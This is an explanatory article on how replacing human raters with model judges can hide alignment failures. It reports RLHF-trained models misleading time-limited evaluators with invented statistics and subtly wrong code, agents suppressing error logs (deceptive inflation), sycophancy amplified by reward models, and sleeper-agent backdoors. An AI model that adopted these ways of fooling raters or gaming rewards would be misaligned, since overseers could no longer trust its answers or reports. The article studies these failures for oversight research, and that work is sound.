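# Human evaluator weaknesses that model judges do not reproduce

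## Human raters, model judges and why one replaces the other

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use ratings of the models' output to train the models and compare them. At first, human raters read and judged the output. Researchers now often use a model judge, a language model that does the rating in a person's place. This rater substitution saves time and money, but it creates a difficulty for alignment research, the study of whether AI systems do what people intend. Some of the failures studied in that field begin with a human mistake, and they may never occur if the model judge doesn't make that mistake.

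*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) records one such mistake. A rater had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was right. The texts in the set averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The question was what would follow from redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. One answer was that the publications could improve overall, and the other was that publishers would end up with more funds. A language model had wrongly picked the second answer and supported it with what looked like quotations, which gave figures of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $25.8 million a year for Australia's. Wen and colleagues class this statistical evidence as fabricated. It is also irrelevant, because growth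 in a national economy does not show that publishers earn more. The rater agreed with the model and gave the "statement and statistics" as the reason.

The rater had only three minutes, so they had to rely on how the argument read. Someone with an hour could have searched the passage for support.

### What the ratings are for

Some ratings are used to measure models without changing them. Visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, type a request and choose the better of two models' replies, and the site ranks models by these votes. For *GDPval*, a test OpenAI built from real professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people in the relevant occupation to compare pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

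Other ratings are used to change the model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues described an early form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person, who did not need to understand the algorithm, compared short stretches of a software agent's behaviour and said which was better. The agent learned from those choices, with no other reward.

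With language models, the procedure starts with a model that can already follow instructions. It writes two answers to the same request, and a rater chooses between them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to record the choice, from a five-point scale between the two answers to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. Developers may reduce even an eight-point scale to a plain preference for one answer before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since the rater has only judged it better than the alternative and both may be wrong.

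Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Developers therefore use the recorded choices to build a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the common starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for ranking things from pairwise contests. It gives every answer a score *r* and ties the scores to the rater's choices like this:

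P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Raters are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen. The reward model is trained to produce the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so the scores reflect raters' habits as well as their good judgment. If raters tend to pick answers that cite statistics, the reward model will tend to score such answers highly, whether the statistics are true or invented.

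In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A common algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization, includes a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much. No person needs to read anything at this stage, so the raters' judgments, including their errors, affect the language model only through the scores.

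### Gold labels, approval and false positives

Researchers need a gold label to tell whether a rater was right. A gold label is the answer taken as correct, established by careful untimed checking or by a complete test. Wen and colleagues had gold labels from QuALITY, a reading dataset in which three to five people settled each answer without a time limit, and from APPS, a set of programming problems in which a program must pass every test. Such gold labels cost too much for everyday training and evaluation, which use quicker ratings instead. Researchers can compare these ratings with gold labels to measure how accurate they are.

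In the invented example below, a model answers ten questions, and each answer is judged by the same human rater, who must decide within a few minutes.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by the gold label? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Does the rater accept it? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |

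The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the rater accepts, here seven out of ten, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that the rater accepts, here two out of four, or 50%.

Suppose the developers train the model further and ask it the same ten questions again. The rater now accepts everything except answer 6, and the approval rate rises to 90%. The model may have corrected answers 9 and 10, or they may be as wrong as before but better argued. A developer without gold labels would see the same progress either way.

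If the answers are still wrong, the false positive rate has doubled to 100%. But the rate can also rise when the rater has become no easier to fool. If the model had really corrected answers 9 and 10, only 7 and 8 would still be wrong, the rater would accept both, and a naive count would again give 100%. Wen and colleagues avoid this by counting only questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. On answers 7 and 8 alone, the rate is 100% both times, which correctly shows no change in the rater.

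### Why researchers use model judges

A model judge receives the output, instructions on what to look for and sometimes a reference answer. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, distinguishes judges that score each output separately from judges that compare two outputs or rank a whole list. A judge can also write an explanation of its verdict. In a more elaborate setup, the judge in *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can replicate AI research, checks a long list of requirements one at a time, using the original paper and the ten most relevant files of the submission.

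The most obvious attraction of model judges is their lower cost. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, and that the same data from a model costs less than a cent. Simple labels cost less, whether they come from people or models. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares ways of labelling hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. Judging long work costs more. The PaperBench judge used about $66 of computing credits per submission, still well below an expert's fee. These figures are prices, however, and *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a comparison of people and models on a language-labelling task, cautions that the price a company charges for access to a model is not the full cost of running it.

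In the same comparison, people needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or around a minute each, while a model took between seconds and minutes. The gap can be small on a single item, but people can work only about eight hours a day, while a model can run around the clock and a researcher can run many copies at once. Larger human efforts also need organising. Lambert describes a contract for preference data, one of the smaller ones at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and much of the early batches likely to be discarded. With a model judge, a researcher can much more easily change one instruction and try again.

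Some alignment testing could hardly be done at its present scale without automation. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025 because, it said, there are far more behaviours to check than researchers can test by hand. One model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a model judge scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery. People read the transcripts that the judge marks as most worrying. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has also used it.

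Model judges also make evaluations easier to repeat, because a second laboratory can run the same judge with the same instructions but cannot reassemble the same crowdworkers under the same conditions. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared single ratings with the majority of three others and found an average error of 0.35 for crowdworkers and 0.1 for GPT-4 with one fixed set of instructions. Researchers can also test a judge's consistency directly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 240 sentence completions from each model in the experiment on a ten-point alignment scale. The researchers then had it score a sample of 100 completions four more times and used a judge from another company as a check.

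A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that model judges also produce false positives and false negatives, and that most existing pipelines either treat their verdicts as truth or apply rough corrections.

### Agreement with people as a test

The usual argument for model judges is that they agree with human raters about as often as human raters agree with each other. The automated grader for GDPval matched human experts 66% of the time, while the experts matched each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert graders and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

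An agreement rate does not show where the judge and the people disagree. If the disagreements are roughly random, they may matter little. If they cluster on wrong answers that persuade people because they are well written, the judge differs from people in the cases where an experiment on misleading answers needs it to behave like them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes give ratings without having a settled opinion, and that a judge's agreement with those ratings is meaningless.

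A model judge can be excellent for one research purpose and misleading for another. A researcher who wants to know whether an answer is correct should want a judge with no human failings, but a researcher studying what happens when people supervise a model needs a judge that makes the mistakes people make. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm for the second purpose. It is a simulator meant to make experiments with artificial raters come out as they would with human ones.

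Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates over human and model data: human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while model ratings have little noise and more bias. The rule understates human bias, because an argument that fools one hurried reader will often fool the next. Collecting more ratings from hurried readers reduces noise, since their random errors offset each other, but it does not correct the errors they share.

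### Four human weaknesses

Four systematic weaknesses of human raters matter most when model judges replace them. *Lack of time* forces raters to skim, check a few obvious points and accept the rest. *Fatigue* reduces attention, so a rater may read an output less carefully late in a long shift than in the morning. *Persuasion and emotion* can sway a rater's verdict through flattery, sympathy, fear or insistence, without any new evidence. *Overreliance* means accepting a system's answer when the rater's own knowledge or the available evidence should have led them to reject it, and fluent, confident explanations make this more likely.

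A model judge does not tire over a shift, and it can read all of a 5,000-token passage that a person with three minutes can only sample. It may still be swayed by a confident explanation or an emotional appeal, because language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings. A systematic rating error is a human-only weakness if people make it and the judge in use does not. If both make it, it is a shared weakness, and an experiment with a model judge may still reveal the damage. Sorting these four weaknesses into the two groups requires evidence from people and from models judging comparable material. It helps readers of an alignment result work out which failures can no longer be seen once a model does the rating.

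## Theory: why a failure caused by rater error can vanish when the rater is replaced

A rater's mistakes can enter an alignment experiment through the reward used in training and through the measurement of the finished model. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that help separate the two effects.

*True quality* is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a working program. The *human rating* is the judgment a person gives under ordinary conditions, often within a few minutes. The *training reward* is the number that the training algorithm is designed to increase. In the programming part of the experiment, a program had true quality if it passed every test in the dataset, about 34 per problem. The human rating came from a student who had ten minutes to examine the program. The training reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because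 people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

A working program will usually do well on all three, but one that handles only the simple cases earns the full reward and may well satisfy the student, although its true quality is zero.

### How optimisation finds the errors

The training reward equals an output's true quality plus an error. Training favours outputs with a high reward, which can come from high quality or from a large error. Errors do damage when they are larger for some outputs than for others. An error of the same size on every output does no harm because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

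Random noise is the mildest case. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for noise that is independent of quality, when both follow a normal distribution:

expected quality = average quality + (reward − average reward) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely values spread. If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores ten points above average is only about five points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) equates this effect with the "optimizer's curse", in which picking the top scorer partly selects for luck. Selection still improves expected quality, and choosing even higher scores never lowers it.

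Systematic human errors do more damage because they are tied to features a model can learn to produce, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a numerical example in which a model gives one of three answers to a question, and the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% spurious appeal.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Spurious appeal | Reward |
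|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sound on the answers the model usually gives, since A is better than B and scores higher. Suppose a developer uses best-of-n sampling, drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. With four draws, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84 because A displaces B, so a developer who stopped there would have no reason to distrust the reward. With 100 draws, C turns up at least once 87% of the time and is selected whenever it does, and the average falls to 0.47.

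Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for this kind of shift. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false, but the result applies to any behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated, among the original model's answers, with exp(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards it. When β is small, the behaviour spreads if answers that show it earn more reward on average than answers that don't. When β is large, a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

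The condition was tested on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As the number of draws grew, best-of-n sampling made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

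If hurried raters give higher scores to answers with invented statistics, training on their ratings will make such statistics more common. If a model judge instead checks each figure against the source passage and marks down the invented ones, the same training algorithm will make them less common. The failure then disappears from the experiment, although people are as easy to mislead as before.

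### Why misleading people takes two measurements

An answer misleads a person when it is wrong and the person accepts it. An accurate model judge can't measure this by itself, because it gives a good estimate of whether the answer is wrong but no information about whether the person accepts it.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions before and after training, and 40 of its answers are wrong both times. People accept 90% of the right answers both times, but the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 70%. A model judge also accepts 90% of the right answers, but it accepts only 10% of the wrong ones both before and after training.

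| Who judges, and when | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before training | 54 | 16 | 70% |
| People, after training | 54 | 28 | 82% |
| Model judge, before training | 54 | 4 | 58% |
| Model judge, after training | 54 | 4 | 58% |

A developer with only the human ratings would report a 12-point gain that doesn't exist. With only the model judge, the developer would correctly report no progress but would miss that people now accept 12 more wrong answers. The developer needs both the human verdicts and the gold labels to see what training did.

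Statistical correction of the judge doesn't close the gap. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula that removes a judge's known errors from its reported score:

corrected accuracy = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (share of right answers accepted − false positive rate)

For the model judge, this gives (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60, which is exactly the true accuracy but gives no information about human raters. Lee and colleagues also treat human evaluation as the ground truth, which works well when people have checked the answers carefully. If the labels came from the hurried raters in the example, the corrected score would estimate their approval rate of 82%, and every misleading answer they accepted would count as correct.

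The formula can also go wrong when someone measures the error rates on one model and applies them to another. With the human raters' old false positive rate of 40%, their new approval rate of 82% converts to an accuracy of 84%, though the true accuracy is still 60%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with real model judges. One judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance at telling right from wrong biology answers by one model and considerably better on answers by another. In the harder of two subjects, a correction shared between the models made the more accurate model look like the worse one, with apparent confidence. The invented example assumes that the judge's error rate stays at 10%. An experimenter has to check this, because training that makes wrong answers more persuasive may affect the judge too.

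### Replacing the reward, the measurement or both

A researcher can replace human raters with a model in the reward, in the measurement, in both or in neither. If people remain in both, a human weakness can shape the training and also show up in the results, provided there are gold labels for comparison. Wen and colleagues trained with rewards derived from human judgment and had people judge the output. The false positive rate rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programs.

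Suppose the researcher keeps the human reward but uses a model judge to measure the results. Training still produces answers that exploit people, but the judge's figure in the example is 58% both before and after training, so the measurement misses the damage. The researcher can still detect it later by showing the trained model's answers to people.

When a model judge supplies the reward, training pushes the model towards whatever that judge scores highly. Later tests may find that people are no easier to mislead than before. That finding is true of this model but is weak evidence about one trained on human ratings. Wen and colleagues ran a related comparison in which they rewarded true correctness. The resulting model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the usual reward had caused the problem.

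When model judges replace people in both training and evaluation, a failure caused by a weakness that only people have can neither develop in training nor show up in evaluation. Using the same judge for both adds a separate problem. If training exploits that judge's own errors, its scores rise and are recorded as progress.

A reward model can carry people's errors into a training run that involves no person, so it isn't always obvious whether people supply the reward. To show how the errors pass through, Shapira and colleagues consider every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the average is positive, a Bradley-Terry reward model that reproduces the raters' choices exactly will give agreeing answers a higher average reward. A preference for agreement in most pairs isn't enough, because a few pairs in which raters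 overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

Reward models in use do show such errors. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Some model judges inherit errors in the same way, because developers fine-tune them on human evaluations. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), such judges inevitably pick up the biases in their data. Even the two-test rule in the programming experiment, a few lines of code, reproduced a human habit of checking only easy cases.

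Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for using feedback from explicit rules or models, which could avoid inheriting raters' biases. Avoiding those biases is an advantage for a developer, but it removes what a researcher on human supervision wants to study.

### Four classes of error

Besides human-only and shared errors, there are errors that only the model judge makes and possible errors that neither makes. The table gives the expected outcome for each case, assuming that training exploits the error wherever it exists and that the researcher checks the output against gold labels.

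| Class of error | Who makes it | Training on the model judge's ratings | Training on human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | People | No failure | Failure |
| Shared | People and the judge | Failure | Failure |
| Model-only | The judge | Failure | No failure |
| Absent | Neither | No failure | No failure |

A researcher who runs only the model-judge experiment needs evidence about people to interpret either result. If no failure appears, the error may be absent, or people may make it when the judge does not. Assuming that it is absent when people do make it leads to false reassurance about human ratings. If a failure appears, people may share the error or only the judge may make it, and mistaking a model-only error for a shared one leads to a false alarm.

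Models and people probably share a preference for assertively stated answers, which *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) attributes to both. The same survey says that models tend to rate output from their own model family more highly, a bias that human raters have no obvious reason to share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a finding that models grading essays penalise minor errors that people discount, which may be another bias specific to models.

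Shared errors are harder to notice without gold labels, because the judge accepts the same wrong answers that people do. Adding a second judge from another company may not help much, because a comparison of more than 350 models, cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even across providers. High agreement with people can also hide shared errors, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends checking whether verdicts change when the question is framed differently, and separating sound agreement from shared error.

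An error's class depends on the working conditions as well as on the rater. A person with three minutes may make an error that they would avoid with three hours, and a model judge that reads only a summary may make errors that it would avoid with the full text.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that one such condition, missing information, is enough to cause failures even when the rater reasons consistently. In their model, an AI agent carries out a task in steps, and each possible course of events has a true value. The rater sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and estimates the value from that belief. The rater then chooses between two records by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these estimates in place of the scores and an added factor for how reliably the rater picks the better-looking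 record. The proof also assumes that the same events always produce the same record and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, RLHF learns how good each course of events *looks* to the rater, so the optimal agent under RLHF is the one that looks best on average.

Lang and colleagues define two errors for comparing agents. Overestimation is the amount by which events look better than they are, and underestimation is the amount by which they look worse. A trained agent fails through *deceptive inflation* when it looks better than a reference agent and causes more overestimation. It fails through *overjustification* when it causes less underestimation than the reference but performs worse, because it spends effort proving that it did well.

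The main theorem compares the agent trained by RLHF with a truly optimal agent. If the optimal agent is not among those that look best, and the trained agent is not truly optimal, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions. Apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The trained agent looks better than the optimal one but performs worse, so this difference is larger for the trained agent. Its overestimation must therefore be higher than the optimal agent's, its underestimation lower, or both.

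Two examples of software installation show how the rater's beliefs about a silent log determine which failure occurs. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. If the rater tends to believe that a silent log means the agent never attempted the installation, hiding the error improves the agent's rating, and the agent learns deceptive inflation. In the second, a successful installation is silent by default, but the agent can switch on a long report that the rater would rather not read. If the rater distrusts silence, the agent learns to produce the report anyway, which is overjustification.

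If a model judge reads the complete record of events and evaluates them correctly, there is no gap between apparent and true value. The theorem's conditions then never hold, and both failures disappear. A judge that sees the same shortened log as the person may still respond differently if it has different expectations about what it means when the log shows nothing. Replacing a trusting person with a suspicious model could turn deceptive inflation into overjustification, so the experiment would show a different failure from the one being studied.

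Knowing what the rater believes helps only partly. In four small test cases with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. In the fourth case, different sets of true values would have produced identical ratings, so even unlimited ratings could not show which set was right.

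The theory covers lack of time only indirectly, as a reason why a rater sees only part of the material. It leaves out fatigue and emotion because the model's rater has no changing internal state. Lang and colleagues regard their assumption of a rational rater as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the theory.

### The case for experiments with people

The theory describes what follows from a given rater error, but it can't establish which errors people make. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that only experiments can answer questions about human reasoning, emotion and bias. They focused on debate, a proposed oversight method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Debate is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it works only if a truthful argument is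 the best way to win.

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust can reach better verdicts once a debater exposes the bias, while a judge who welcomes confirmation of their bias gives debaters a reason to exploit that bias. Their intuition was that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they did not know which side people fall on.

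Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing the model debaters with people and keeping a human judge. This is the reverse of rater substitution because it keeps the human part of the system, which they expected to stay the same while the algorithms changed. In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and never corrected it. In a later debate on a different question, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater.

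They also warned that such a test means little unless the debaters are good at lying. If the dishonest side argues badly, the honest side wins for reasons that won't apply to a capable AI. Their main worry was that an experiment would make an oversight method look sound when it isn't. Using a model judge is another way to make the same mistake, since the model may be above the threshold while people are below it.

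Models can now debate in ordinary language, which removes the original reason for using human debaters, but the reason for using a human judge remains. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) still describes human bias as an important uncertainty for debate and notes that researchers have done little empirical work on it in this setting.

The usual reply is that experiments with models alone can still test the mechanism, and faster. If a weaker model can supervise a stronger one through debate, the method has passed a test it might have failed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) follows this design, with weaker language models as judges. The reply is persuasive when the question concerns optimisation itself. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on 100,000 of its verdicts. As they optimised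 harder against a small model, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. They fitted a formula for best-of-n sampling to results with up to 1,000 draws and confirmed it with up to 60,000. Repeating this with people would have cost far too much.

Such an experiment shows that optimisation exploits the difference between a reward and the standard behind it, but not how far that standard departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Their large reward model's scores were correct by definition, so nothing in the experiment could fool it. Findings about how errors grow under optimisation may carry over from models to people, but if a model judge doesn't make a particular error, that is no reason to expect that people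 won't make it.

Even though human ratings are expensive, researchers may not have to choose between the two kinds of experiment. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a model judge rate everything and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings where the model predicts people's verdicts poorly. Detecting misleading answers would also require gold labels for the subsample and enough wrong answers in it to estimate how many of them people accept.

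## Training experiments measured with time-limited people

In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues compared human verdicts with gold labels before and after training the model, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They called the effect they were looking for "unintended sophistry" because they did not intend their instructions, examples or rewards to make the model deceive anyone. Many earlier experiments had deliberately produced misleading models and assumed that the findings would also apply to models that became misleading unintentionally.

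### Two tasks and two small models

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, with the four possible answers cut to the correct one and the wrong one that had drawn the most votes, so guessing would be right half the time. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. For the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS.

Each task used a different model with about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Meta's Llama 2 answered the reading questions and was first trained to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. Deepseek-Coder wrote the programs and was first trained to imitate reference solutions. Both models then went through reinforcement learning, and the experiments compared each model before and after this stage. Both were small even for 2024, and today's leading systems are far more capable.

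### Three rewards, none from a live rater

No person rated anything while the models trained. For the reading task, one reward came from a reward model trained on 8,525 human verdicts about answers and their arguments. Khan and colleagues (2024) had collected those verdicts for a debate experiment in which raters had no time limit. A second, more general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Arena, a public voting site where visitors might spend only a minute on a vote.

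Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used the two-test rule, which rewards a program for passing the two simplest tests. A test counted as simple if many of the untrained model's programs passed it. People in the pilot study had written an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers.

The rule, which used two easy tests, predicted the student evaluators' verdicts better than a program's true correctness did. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation for true correctness was 0.49.

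### The evaluators

Human evaluators made all the measurements. For the reading task, these were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each evaluation and could write and run their own tests.

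Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and after a trial round dropped those who were careless, cheated or had very low accuracy, particularly readers who agreed blindly with the model. This screening probably makes the results conservative, since it removed some of the people easiest to mislead.

Evaluators rated their confidence in the model's output on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as acceptance. For reading tasks, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. For programs, they earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 at 75%, $2 for "unsure", and, for a wrong verdict, $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence.

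The payment scheme for the programming task deliberately and strongly discouraged students from expressing doubt. A student with no idea whether a program works can expect $5 from claiming certainty and $2 from admitting doubt. The stated confidence levels are therefore unreliable as probabilities, as Wen and colleagues warn. The choice between accepting and rejecting is more trustworthy, because students can always expect to earn more by choosing the verdict they think is more likely.

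For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions. In 200 of these, the two versions of the model were both right or both wrong, and in the other 50 only one was right. The researchers reweighted the results to reflect how common each case was. Evaluators did not know which version had produced an output and never judged the same question twice.

### Approval rose and accuracy did not

The error rate in this table is the share of all human verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

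| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Human error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on sudden changes in the behaviour of trained models.

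After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points, while their approval rate rose by only 6. If the model's answers were correct as often as before, the share of verdicts that wrongly accepted an answer grew by about 11 points and the share that wrongly rejected one grew by about 5. Misplaced trust therefore explains only part of the increase in errors, and training had made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

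People also became more confident in their mistakes. On reading questions, more of them accepted wrong answers with full confidence. On programs, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Ruling out careless or unlucky evaluators

Reduced effort by the people checking the trained models' output does not seem to explain the results. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

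Another possible explanation is that a few gullible evaluators drove the averages. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each person's error rate on the two versions. It rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in the programming task. A rise this large would be very unlikely by chance in the two reading cases (p = 0.003 each). The evidence from the programming task is weaker (p = 0.049), as expected with only ten people.

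The control models, which were trained on true correctness, suggest that the usual reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself. On a subset of 160 questions, accuracy went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The reading model was not rewarded for improving its arguments, which were often so unconvincing that people chose "unsure". When judging programs, people became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

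### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. At first the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, and people noticed, but later it looked relevant. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who looked up the quotation. Its arguments were also more consistent. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to catch in three minutes.

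In the programming task, wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five, even though the model had never seen these tests. In one example, the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed only 27% of the full test set, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their tests, the same kind of check that the reward had imitated. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people tend to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

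### A detector that missed the problem

A tool that examines a model's internal activity might catch misleading output that people miss. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built one, called a probe, to detect a "sleeper agent", a model that some of the same researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% means that every flawed program ranks above every sound one.

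Wen and colleagues strengthened the method and tried many settings. The method still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than chance at identifying the incorrect programs their own model wrote. A method that catches planted deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that nobody planted.

Despite this failure, the model may still have an internal sign of being wrong, which a probe trained on the right examples might find. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, treats a similar near-chance result as a failure to transfer from one task to another.

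### Did the models have the passage?

The most serious challenge to the reading results comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the published code. They found that during training the program cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

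The reward models received no passage and scored each answer from the question, the two options and the argument. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix lists the training inputs without a passage but doesn't discuss the consequences. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. If the model being trained also lacks the passage, it has little chance of finding the right answer, so it can raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

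They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They switched to Llama 3.1 to make room for the text, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the original result also seems to depend on the model or prompts.

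Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, which they say has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. They object that this experiment reveals little about how often normal training with paid raters has the same effect. They had computing time to correct only one of the three training set-ups. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's wrong answers, still 28% of the total, would mislead people more than before.

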